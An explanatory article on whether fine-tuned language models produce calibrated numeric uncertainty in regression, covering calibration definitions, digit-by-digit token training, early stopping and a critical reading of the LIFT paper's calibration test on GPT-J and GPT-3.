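# Do fine-tuned language models give calibrated uncertainty on regression tasks, and how can it be checked?

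## What does it mean for a model's numeric predictions to be calibrated?

Regression means predicting a number, such as a temperature or a program's running time, from a description of the case. Such predictions are seldom exact, so forecasters often attach a range or a full set of probabilities to them. The forecasts are calibrated if those probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about nine in ten measured values should fall inside the ranges labelled 90%. A language model can do regression by writing the number as text. It produces text piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random, so it can give a different number each time it is asked the same question. The spread of those numbers may or may not resemble the spread of real measurements.

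### One prompt, twenty numbers

Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *LIFT*, turned tables of numbers into sentences and fine-tuned language models on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, for example on a thousand short sentences such as "when x=3, y=10.35". It keeps the model's architecture and training objective the same, and raises the probability of the text that followed "y=" in each example. To get a prediction, the tester gives the model a sentence that stops before the answer, and a few lines of code convert the completed text into a number.

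A language model produces a number such as 10.35 one token at a time, where a token is a short chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary. In some models every digit is its own token. One of them is Llama-2-7B, which Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) used for the main experiments in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. Llama-2-7B produces 10.35 in five steps: 1, 0, the decimal point, 3, 5. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the digits so far, and the program draws one token according to these probabilities. The probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens, including the one for stopping after the 5. Repeated sampling therefore draws from a predictive distribution over values, as Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement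 Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, although the model never writes down a mean or a standard deviation.

The temperature setting can change the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them as they are. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one, so twenty runs all give the same number. A spread of zero can therefore result from the setting alone. Dinh and colleagues used 0 for ordinary predictions and 1 for their calibration test. The temperature-0 answer also need not be in the middle of the distribution. Piskorz and colleagues treat it as a by-product of choosing token by token, and distinguish it from the mean and the median, which they estimate from 100 draws.

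Running the prompt for x=3 twenty times at temperature 1 gives 9.1, 10.8, 11.6 and so on. The average of these outputs is 10.4, and their spread, measured by the standard deviation, is 1.

### Error, noise and doubt

Whether 1 is a good spread depends on the data. Write each measurement as

y = f(x) + noise,

where f(x) is the average value at x, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ(x). Suppose that f(3) is 10 and σ(3) is 1, and that the average of the draws stays at 10.4 however many the tester takes. The model's point prediction then has an error of 0.4. More draws will not shrink it, since it belongs to this trained model at this input.

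Even someone who knew f exactly would miss the next measurement by about 1, because of the observation noise, σ(3). This is called aleatoric uncertainty, which *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines as noise inherent in the observations. It can be constant or depend on the input. In the paper's example of input-dependent noise, a model estimating distance from a photograph should be confident when the scene is richly textured, but not when it shows a blank wall.

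There is also doubt about f(3) itself, because a finite training set is compatible with many functions. Kendall and Gal call this epistemic or model uncertainty, and enough data would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases, but could resolve only the second by checking a dictionary. Model uncertainty also differs from the error of 0.4, because with very little data the doubt about f(3) may be large even if the model happens to predict 10.0.

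Kendall and Gal warn that a network with one fixed set of weights can learn the size of the noise at each input without capturing model uncertainty. This matters for the twenty draws because they also come from a single fine-tuned model with one fixed set of weights.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest, partly because what counts as noise depends on what the input records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping groups of points that separate cleanly once a second feature is available. Similarly, part of σ(3) might become predictable if the sentences mentioned another variable besides x. Researchers also disagree about models that are too simple for the data. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some count everything that the best model of a given type leaves unexplained as aleatoric,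 while others count only what no model could remove. In the formula above, σ(x) has the second meaning.

Model uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that enough data would remove. Young (2026) objects to this definition in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a case where all the training examples come from one input and the question concerns another. More examples from the old input don't reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation at the new input removes it entirely. Something similar may happen when a model is fine-tuned on values of x between −10 and 0 and then prompted at x=5. The usual definition still works if "enough data" includes data from the region where the prediction is needed.

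### Right on average and right at each input

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) is the source of the standard vocabulary. It defines calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, so assessing calibration requires both. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which one can measure without any observations.

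*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives the definition that most machine-learning work starts from. The predicted p-quantile is the value below which the forecast places a probability p. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1, a share p of the observations falls below the predicted p-quantile over a long run of cases. This is overall calibration, because the share is calculated across all inputs together.

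Calibration at each input is much stricter than calibration on average. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) define it in *Beyond Pinball Loss* as requiring that, at every x and for every p, the probability that y falls below the predicted p-quantile is p. A model meets this condition only if its predictive distribution is the true one at every x. People who rely on one particular prediction care about this kind of calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a medical patient who wants to know how reliable a test is in her case rather than on average.

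The claim "the spread matches the noise" belongs at this stricter level but covers only part of it. Dinh and colleagues found that the standard deviation of twenty draws "nearly matches" that of the noisy training data, and concluded that their model was calibrated. They compared the two at each input, which is a stronger test than checking overall coverage, but they compared only the widths of the distributions. In the example at x=3, the spread equals the noise exactly, but the model's centre is off by 0.4. If both distributions are normal, the model's 90% interval therefore contains only about 87% of new measurements. If the centre were off by 1, it would contain 74%. The shape can also be wrong. A model that outputs 9 half the time and 11 the other half has the right mean and standard deviation, but it never produces a value near 10, where the measurements are densest.

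A small calculation shows how much overall calibration can differ from input-by-input calibration. Half the inputs have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. Three models all predict f(x) perfectly but differ in their uncertainty. The first uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.17 at every input. The second uses an equal mixture of the two noise distributions at every input. The third adapts its spread to the input.

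| Predictive distribution around f(x) | Interval | Coverage where noise is 0.5 | Coverage where noise is 1.5 | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant spread 1.17 | 90% | 99.99% | 80% | 90% |
| Normal, constant spread 1.17 | 50% | 89% | 40% | 64% |
| Constant blend of both noises | 90% | 99.99% | 80% | 90% |
| Constant blend of both noises | 50% | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| Normal, spread 0.5 or 1.5 to fit the input | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
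| Normal, spread 0.5 or 1.5 to fit the input | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All of these models would pass a test that checked only their 90% intervals. The constant normal fails when the 50% intervals are checked too, which is why calibration is required at every p. The blend is perfectly calibrated overall at every p, but it is wrong at every input because its intervals are far too wide in one half of the data and too narrow in the other.

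### What sharpness adds

Calibrated forecasts can differ in how informative they are, so forecasters usually also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that, 10,000 times, draws a hidden state from a standard normal distribution and then an observation from a normal distribution centred on that state, with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the state and predicts the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always predicts the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% and 90.7%, but the ideal forecaster's were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

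In the example with two noise levels, the rule helps if sharpness is measured by interval width. The adaptive model's 90% intervals are 3.29 wide on average, and the blend's are about 3.84. The rule doesn't help if sharpness is measured by average variance, as Kuleshov and colleagues propose, because both models then score 1.25. This tie follows from a result of Gneiting and colleagues. They prove that a constant forecast with overall calibration has a variance at least as large as the average of the true variances, and that the two are equal when the true means are all the same, as they are here once f(x) is subtracted.

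That floor does not apply to forecasts that vary from case to case. The same paper constructs a pair of forecasts that pass the overall test even though their total variance is smaller than the true total. They are too narrow where the noise is large and too wide where it is small. A narrow forecast with good overall coverage may therefore still be bad.

It would be better to check calibration at each input, but this is impossible with ordinary data without further assumptions. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves this for any forecaster that always gives the same distribution for the same input, when inputs vary continuously. Each input typically occurs only once, and one measurement isn't enough to tell how widely others would have scattered. One can check groups of inputs instead, which is worth doing because a model with good overall calibration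 may, in an example from the paper, put its median too high for all men and too low for all women. Chung and colleagues describe a stricter version that requires correct coverage in every sizeable subset of the inputs.

*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that on real data sets only the forecasts and outcomes are available, and the true distribution is unknown. A tester who generates artificial data chooses the true spread, σ(x), and can compare the model's predicted spread with it.

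### Why calibration of yes/no answers does not carry over

Kuleshov and colleagues explain that, for yes/no questions, events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time. Calibration on multiple-choice questions can be checked the same way, by comparing the probability of the chosen option with the share of correct choices.

A user learns very little from the probability a model gives its chosen number, because that probability depends on how many decimals the answer has. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and answers have two decimals, even a perfect model gives its most likely number a probability of only about 0.4%. With one decimal, that rises to about 4%, although the forecast is no better. Counting exact matches doesn't help either, because 10.34 and 50 would count as equally wrong when the measurement is 10.35.

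Wang, Beck and colleagues (2022) observe in *Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction of Pre-trained Models for Text Regression* that a conventional regression network outputs a single number, without the probabilities a classifier gives for each option. A language model that writes digits does produce probabilities, but for pieces of text rather than for numeric values. The strings 9.98 and 10.02 are close in value but differ in their first digit, while 10.02 and 19.02 start with the same digit but are far apart. High confidence in the first token therefore does not imply a narrow range of values. Estimating the probabilities of values requires sampling whole numbers or adding up the probabilities of complete strings.

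Probability forecasts can be grouped by value, such as all forecasts of 0.8, but two predictive distributions over numbers are rarely identical. The quantile definition pools all inputs, which means that uninformative uncertainty estimates can satisfy it. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which an artificial forecaster picks the width of its distribution at random, regardless of the input or outcome, and still satisfies the definition exactly at every level.

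Levi and colleagues propose grouping cases by predicted spread and requiring that, within each group, the average squared error equals the predicted variance. This rules out the random widths but not a constant spread. In the example above, a normal distribution with a spread of 1.12 everywhere satisfies the new definition, yet its 50% intervals cover about 63% of the data. Levi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, alongside the calibration error, how much the predicted spreads vary from case to case, which is zero for a constant forecaster.

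## How can training on tokens teach a model the size of the noise?

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, which has no explicit term for standard deviation. The model's draws can still scatter as widely as real measurements, because digit probabilities can represent almost any distribution over numbers and the average loss on new data is lowest when that distribution is the true one. But a training set often has only one measurement per input, and in that case a model with no spread in its predictions has the lowest training loss.

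### Each digit narrows an interval

The simplest case is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. The first digit after the point places the number in the lower or upper half of the range, and each later digit picks the lower or upper half of the interval that remains. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, use the example of 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary. The digit 0 gives the interval from 0 to 1/2, the first 1 narrows it to 1/4 to 1/2, and the second 1 narrows it to 3/8 to 1/2. A three-digit string represents the whole of its last interval.

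Suppose that the measurements at one input follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1. A model that matches this distribution has the following probabilities on the way to 011:

| Digits so far | Interval | Probability that the next digit is 0 | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.285 | 0.715 |
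| 01 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.439 | 0.561 |

The product 0.500 × 0.715 × 0.561 is 0.20, which is the share of measurements between 3/8 and 1/2. The same calculation for the other seven strings gives the whole distribution as a histogram with eight bars.

These conditional probabilities depend on the size of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of a 1 after the first 0 would be 0.99 instead of 0.715, because hardly any measurements would fall below 1/4. Most of the information about the spread is in the first few digits. Reading each string as the midpoint of its interval gives a standard deviation of 0.250 with one digit, 0.226 with two and 0.222 with three, compared with the true value of 0.220 for the cut-off distribution.

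Decimal digits work the same way, with ten branches at each step. In ordinary text, though, a leading 1 may begin 1.2, 10.35 or 1,000. Piskorz and colleagues note that the order of magnitude often depends on late tokens, such as the decimal point or the end of the number. Song and Bahri avoid this problem with two formats. The normalised format rescales all values to between 0 and 1 and writes a fixed number of digits. The unnormalised format resembles scientific notation, with a sign, the sign and digits of the exponent, and the leading digits of the number. With three exponent digits and four leading digits, 1.23456789 × 10⁻²²² becomes + − 2 2 2 1 2 3 4. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses a similar format to make numeric predictions about computer programs.

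Many language models also have tokens that cover several digits. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this case. The correct probability of a next token is the total probability of all numbers whose token strings match the tokens so far and continue with that token, divided by the total probability of all numbers that match the tokens so far. The binary table is a special case of this rule.

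### Why the true distribution has the lowest expected loss

For one training example, the cross-entropy loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens of the observed answer. Since the token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole number, this sum is −log q(y), where q is the model's predictive distribution at that input and y is the observed value. If the measurements at the input follow the distribution p, the expected loss is

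−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the noise, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. It is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, and it is zero only if q equals p. So the expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the true one, including its spread.

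Suppose the measurements and the model's predictions are both normally distributed with the same centre, and have standard deviations σ and s. The expected loss is then log s + σ²/(2s²) plus a constant, which is smallest when s = σ. A spread half the size of the noise adds 0.81 to the expected loss, and a spread twice the size adds 0.32. The narrow spread adds more because some measurements then fall where the model gives almost no probability.

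This loss ignores numeric distance, which is a common objection to it. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) notes this about its own training method, and Song and Bahri acknowledge that it can make training on number strings look unprincipled. If the observed value is 10.02, the loss depends only on the probability of the string 10.02, not on whether the rest of the probability is on 10.01 or on 50. This does no harm at the optimum, because a model that gives every string the right probability also has the right distances between its draws.

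A model whose loss is close to the minimum can still have a badly wrong standard deviation. If a model matches normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, moving 1% of its probability to a value 50 units away raises the expected loss by only about 0.01, but raises the standard deviation of the draws to about 5. Song and Bahri describe the same weakness in practice, where a model may have a tiny probability of producing an enormous outlier.

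The lack of distance between tokens also affects how much data training needs, because the model has to learn which tokens represent nearby values. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* reports that a few digit tokens work far better than a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. Three digits with ten choices each cover the same thousand values, and each digit token appears much more often in the training data. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes digit-by-digit prediction as binning in several steps, with the ordinary histogram as the one-step case.

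### How many digits the data can support

Song and Bahri prove a theorem about how well a digit model recovers a distribution from N measurements. They assume that the model is "K-bit universal", which means that its weights can be set to produce any distribution over the 2^K strings of K binary digits. They also assume that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the data.

Under these assumptions the trained model is a histogram. The loss over N measurements is lowest when each string's probability equals the share of measurements in its interval. Stopping after the first k digits gives a coarser histogram with 2^k bars, so a model trained on K digits contains K histograms at once. The error is the squared gap between the true density g and the estimated one, added up over the range from 0 to 1. Its expected value is approximately

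(4^−k / 12) ∫ g′(y)² dy + 2^k / N,

where g′ is the slope of the density. The first term is the bias, which arises because flat bars cannot follow a slope, and every extra digit divides it by four. The second is the variance, which comes from having too few measurements in each bar, and every extra digit doubles it. For the cut-off normal distribution above, the integral is about 9.45, and 1,000 measurements give these values:

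| Digits | Bars | Bias term | Variance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.000 | 1.024 | 1.024 |

The best choice is four binary digits, slightly more than one decimal digit. Song and Bahri tested the formula on this distribution with 1,024 and 16,384 measurements. With 16,384, the best length was about five digits, as the formula predicts. With 1,024 measurements and more than nine digits, a conventional histogram model still followed the formula closely, but the digit model had a much lower error. Song and Bahri suggest that the network and its training favour smooth distributions, so the digit model does not reproduce the jagged histogram that the theorem assumes.

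The theorem is about the fine shape of the distribution, which is much harder to learn than its width. A histogram with 1,024 bars and 1,000 measurements is very ragged, but its standard deviation is typically within about 2% of the true one. The number of digits therefore matters little for whether the spread matches the noise. The number of measurements at each input matters far more, but the theorem assumes that all N measurements come from the same distribution.

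### One observation per input

In most regression data each input occurs once, so N is 1. If the only training sentence about x=3 ends in 10.35, the loss on that sentence falls to zero when the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1. Every draw at x=3 is then 10.35. A model flexible enough to do this for every training input would have the lowest possible training loss, and its draws at each of those inputs would have no spread, however noisy the data.

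To predict a realistic spread, the model must combine information from several inputs. Suppose it cannot distinguish m nearby inputs whose measurements have the same true mean. It must then predict one distribution for all of them, and the training loss is lowest when that distribution is the histogram of their m measurements. The expected variance of this histogram is (1 − 1/m)σ², where σ² is the true variance of the noise. This is zero for one measurement, half the true variance for two, and 90% of it for ten.

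Pooling too widely has the opposite effect, because the average value changes from input to input. If the pool covers a stretch of length w on which f(x) is a straight line with slope b, this change adds b²w²/12 to the variance. With σ = 1, a slope of 3 and a pool of length 1, the values in a pool with many examples would have a standard deviation of about 1.32. A flexible model can learn the slope separately and pool only the deviations from the line, but only if it treats the line as smooth and the deviations as noise.

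The training loss doesn't determine that choice, so it must come from the model and the way it learns. Song and Bahri's result with 1,024 measurements is some evidence of such a tendency. But it concerns smoothness across values of y at a single input, and learning the noise from single observations also requires smoothness across x.

Stopping the training early also helps. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simpler problem with noisy yes/no labels, in which the model has at least as many effective parameters as training examples and can fit every label perfectly. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1. The mean squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities then stays above a fixed level, even with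 more data. With a well-chosen stopping point, the gap shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

A binary digit is also a yes/no outcome, so the result suggests what might happen to each digit's probability. But Wu and colleagues assume a linear model of the correct form and normally distributed inputs, and a language model meets neither condition. Their stopping rule also depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. For example, one version stops when the training loss first falls to the true model's loss on the same data.

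With artificial data, a tester can estimate the loss that the true model would have. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to two decimals, has an entropy of about 6.02 in natural-log units, so that loss would be about 6.02 per answer, summed over the answer's tokens. A training loss clearly below this means the model has begun to fit individual measurements. With real data, a tester can watch the loss on held-out examples instead. Song and Bahri held out a tenth of the training data and stopped training when the loss on it had not improved for five passes.

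### What the small decoders achieved

Song and Bahri produced the digits with a small transformer trained from scratch, not a pretrained language model. The transformer had one to three layers and was attached to a conventional network that processed the input features. It could output only tokens that formed a valid number. In most of their tests on real regression problems, with up to 10,000 training examples, this digit decoder ranked the outcomes better than the same network with an ordinary single-number output.

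To test the predictive distribution, Song and Bahri first drew samples on one-dimensional problems of various shapes, with unlimited training data, and plotted them against the truth. The samples followed the overall shapes with a few stray points, which mixture models and histograms also produced. Lower temperatures and rules that discard unlikely tokens removed some stray points but also cut off parts of the true distribution. A temperature of about 1 gave the best match, as expected, because the training loss applies to the probabilities before any rescaling. They judged the match by eye and did not compare the spread of the samples with the noise at each input.

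They also measured the negative log-likelihood of test examples on 25 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. Lower values are better. The comparison included a mixture density network, which predicts a weighted sum of normal distributions, and a histogram with a fixed set of bins. These are four of the results:

| Data set | Mixture of normals | Unnormalised digits | Normalised digits | Histogram |
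|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| Bike | 4.59 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Kin 40K | 7.49 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| TamiElectric | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2.70 |

The mixture had the best score on 13 data sets, and one of the digit decoders did best on the other 12. The decoders never scored above 0.7, while the mixture sometimes did very poorly. The histogram was worse than both decoders on every data set. Song and Bahri conclude that the decoders are more reliable.

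These scores probably aren't on the same scale, though. On TamiElectric, they are close to what a flat forecast would score under three different measures: 0 for a density over a range of length 1, log 2 (0.69) for a single binary digit, and log 16 (2.77) for a choice among 16 equal bins, the smallest number of bins in the experiment. The decoders' scores therefore look like averages per digit, and the histogram's like the score of a whole bin. If so, the table can't be used to tell which method fits best. It would still show that the decoders avoided extreme overconfidence, because a test value given almost no probability would have raised their average sharply.

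### Do pretrained chat models learn distributions in the same way?

Song and Bahri expect large language models to do somewhat worse than the decoders in their paper, because common vocabularies merge digits and common sampling settings may select invalid tokens. Baldelli and colleagues tested language models more directly by fine-tuning 12 chat models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to answer requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. One version of the training supplied the correct probability of every possible next token, while the other used plain cross-entropy training on numbers drawn from the distribution.

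Each model's error was the average distance between 1,000 sorted draws and the corresponding quantiles of the true distribution, divided by the width of that distribution's central 90%. Fine-tuning typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B with plain cross-entropy training, it fell from 0.227 to 0.053 for familiar types of distribution with new parameters, and from 0.246 to 0.116 for types that were absent from training. On four models, the two versions showed no clear difference after about the same number of training steps. Sampled numbers alone were enough to teach the distribution, as the cross-entropy argument implies.

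The task was easier than regression in two ways. Over the course of training, the models saw 32 sampled answers to each request, rather than a single observation per input. Each request also gave the distribution and its parameters, so the models learned to produce draws with a stated standard deviation, while a regression model has to infer the standard deviation from scattered measurements.

### When next-token training calibrates the final answer

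Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, an Apple study. They ask why language models trained only on tokens often have calibrated confidence in the meaning of their answers. They count strings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as one answer, and define the model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that match the most common one.

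If a model is miscalibrated, so that only 60% of its answers are correct when its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of the top answer in those cases would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its expected loss. They then make the plausible but unproven assumption that training has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

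The model has to make the adjustment token by token, starting before the answer is complete. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a small addition to the network would be enough if the model can estimate, at each point, how likely it is to end up with its top answer. They therefore predict calibration when a model can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

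They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. The same models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, which fits the prediction, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. Chat models were often overconfident. Across three versions of Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the cross-entropy loss, left calibration largely intact. Calibration was damaged by a further stage that used a different loss to train the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

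Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models whose distributions were easier to predict had smaller calibration errors.

The same argument applies to the spread of numeric predictions. Suppose that, across all inputs where a model predicts a normal distribution with spread s, the root-mean-square error of its centres against new observations is e. The loss for this group is log s + e²/(2s²) plus a constant, which is lowest when s equals e. A model that training has brought to this minimum in every group meets the condition of Levi and colleagues that the predicted variance should equal the average squared error in each group. Because e includes mistakes in the centre as well as the noise, the spread that gives the lowest loss on new data is slightly larger than the noise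 when the centres are imperfect. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and every centre is off by 0.4, the best spread is 1.08.

This extension goes beyond what the paper establishes. The paper tests the probability of the most common answer, which is tiny for a measurement with two decimals. Its theory allows any rule for grouping answers, so numbers could be grouped as "above 10" and "10 or below", but the experiments did not include noisy measurements. Nakkiran and colleagues expect some weak form of calibration in models of continuous values too, but they explain that their argument does not extend to the full distribution over many possible answers, because there are too many possible adjustments for a model to learn them all from limited data. The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training data, so it gives no assurance for values of x outside the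 training range.

There is some evidence that a language model's internal state encodes the distribution of its numeric answers before it writes them. Piskorz and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict Llama-2-7B's forecasts from its internal state before it produced the first digit. The probes identified the order of magnitude of the typical answer more than 90% of the time, and their 90% intervals contained about 91% of the answers later sampled from the model. The model had not been fine-tuned and was continuing a series of numbers in the prompt. The result supports the condition that Nakkiran and colleagues identify, but it doesn't show whether the sampled answers were as widely spread as real observations.

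Early stopping also matters because this argument depends on the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that language models tend to be better calibrated than image classifiers because developers usually stop training them before the test loss rises. Developers often keep training classifiers as long as accuracy improves, even if the test loss gets worse. A language model fine-tuned for many passes over a small table of numbers may likewise lose the calibration that a shorter run would have given it.

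## What did the first direct test on fine-tuned GPT models find?

In 2022, Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT models on noisy numerical data and compared the spread of repeated draws from each model with the scatter of the training data. The spread grew with the input, as the noise did. They concluded that the models were calibrated, but they judged the match from plots without computing a score. The test takes up one paragraph and two figures of a long paper on how well fine-tuned language models handle ordinary classification and regression.

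### Six functions with growing noise

Dinh and colleagues used artificial data, so they knew the true noise at every input. For each of six functions, they drew 1,000 values of x at random between −10 and 10 and added noise to f(x).

| Function | f(x) before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Linear | x |
| Quadratic | x² |
| Exponential | e^(0.2x) |
| Cosine | cos(0.5πx) |
| L1-norm | absolute value of x |
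| Piecewise linear | x − 1 below −3, 0 from −3 to 3, x + 1 from 3 upwards |

They rescaled the functions to lie between −9 and 9. The noise had a standard deviation of σ(x) = (x + 10)/10, which rises from 0 at the left end of the input range (x = −10) to 2 at the right end (x = 10). Their other experiments with artificial regression data used a standard deviation of 0.1 at every input by default.

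Using the same noise with six functions rules out a shortcut. On the linear function, the noise and y both increase with x, so a model could get the spread roughly right by varying its answers more when y is high. That would fail on the cosine function, which has the same value at x = −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 but noise of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 respectively.

Nearly every input occurred only once, so the models had to learn the noise from single measurements. But there were about fifty training examples per unit of x, so each input had many close neighbours.

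### From a training sentence to twenty draws

Dinh and colleagues mainly used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, because other researchers could reproduce the results. They used a version with weights compressed to 8 bits and fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which they could fine-tune only through the company's interface. Unless they state otherwise, they used Ada, the smallest of the four GPT-3 versions in the paper.

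Each training text had a question in a fixed form, such as "When we have x1=3, what should be y?", followed by three hash signs (###), an answer such as "y=10.35", and three at signs (@@@) to mark the end. At test time, a program converted the part of the model's output before the end mark into a number.

Sometimes that part is not a number. When this happened in ordinary predictions, which use a temperature of 0, Dinh and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.75 and tried again up to five times. If every attempt failed, they used the average of the training values. They report that failures were very rare, but they do not explain how they handled them in the calibration test, where the temperature was already 1. If they used the training average there too, a single failure could matter. On the linear function at x = −9, the true value is about −8.1, the noise is 0.1 and the training average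 is close to 0. Replacing one of twenty draws with that average would raise the standard deviation of the draws from 0.1 to about 1.8.

For the calibration test, they queried each model at 103 grid inputs between −10 and 10. They took 20 draws at each input, or 2,060 per function, and plotted the standard deviation of each set.

### The reported match

Dinh and colleagues report that, for GPT-J, the standard deviation of the draws nearly matched that of the noisy training data on all six functions. They describe the GPT-3 results similarly and conclude that both models are calibrated, by which they mean that "the prediction reflects the confidence".

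This is looser than the usual definition in terms of quantiles.

### What the eye can miss

The vertical axis of the GPT-J plots runs from 0 to 4, so a difference of 0.2 is only a twentieth of the height. At x = −8, where the noise is 0.2, a model could have twice the correct spread and still appear to match. The plotted values also fluctuate, since a standard deviation estimated from 20 draws is typically off by about a sixth. Dinh and colleagues give no numerical score for the match and no intervals around the plotted values, so a reader can't tell whether "nearly" means within 10% or within 40%.

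Dinh and colleagues also do not make clear what they compared the draws with. Most training inputs have only one observation, and a single observation has no standard deviation, so getting one requires either grouping neighbouring points or using the formula for σ(x). They do not explain which they did, and the caption of the GPT-J figure just refers to the observations plotted in the top row.

If they grouped training points, the comparison has a further weakness. The model has already seen those values, and a group that happened to be widely scattered would widen both its predictions and the reference. New observations would avoid this problem, and they would have been easy to generate because the data came from a formula. They would also have made it possible to count how many fell inside the model's 90% intervals.

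Such a count would also have detected errors in the centre of the predictions, which a comparison of standard deviations misses. Dinh and colleagues measured point errors in separate experiments with less noise and 200 training examples. They used the relative absolute error, which is the model's total absolute error divided by that of always predicting the average. GPT-J scored 0.08 on the linear function, or about 0.36 in units of y. If the centre were off by that much at x = −8, a 90% interval of the right width would contain only about 44% of new observations. On the cosine function GPT-J scored 0.38, or about 2.2 in units of y if the rescaled function runs from −9 to 9, which is larger than the noise anywhere in the calibration test. The errors were probably smaller with 1,000 examples, but the calibration results do not include them.

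### The missing baseline

The same paper compares the accuracy of GPT-J and GPT-3 with that of up to seven standard regression methods, including Gaussian processes, which produce their own uncertainty estimates. The calibration test doesn't compare the models with any of these methods, so it's hard to know how difficult the task was.

A very simple method would do well on part of the test. For each grid input, it would calculate the standard deviation of the y values of the 20 nearest training examples. With 1,000 examples, these neighbours would span about 0.4 on the x axis, and the linear function changes little over that distance. At x = 1, where the noise is 1.1, the method would give about 1.1. A language model that matches the noise on this function has therefore done no better than a lookup in the training data.

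The cosine function is much harder. It is steepest at x = 1, and if it fills the range from −9 to 9, the same lookup would give about 2.0 instead of 1.1 because it would count the slope as noise. A good match there would be evidence that the model had learned the curve and the scatter separately. The reported match includes the cosine function, but without a score for each function, we can't tell whether the model did worse there, or by how much.

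### Settings chosen for accuracy

Dinh and colleagues chose their training settings by relative absolute error on a validation set. For regression, they chose between 2, 6 and 10 passes through the training data for GPT-J, and between three learning-rate settings for GPT-3. They do not report which settings they used for the models they tested for calibration.

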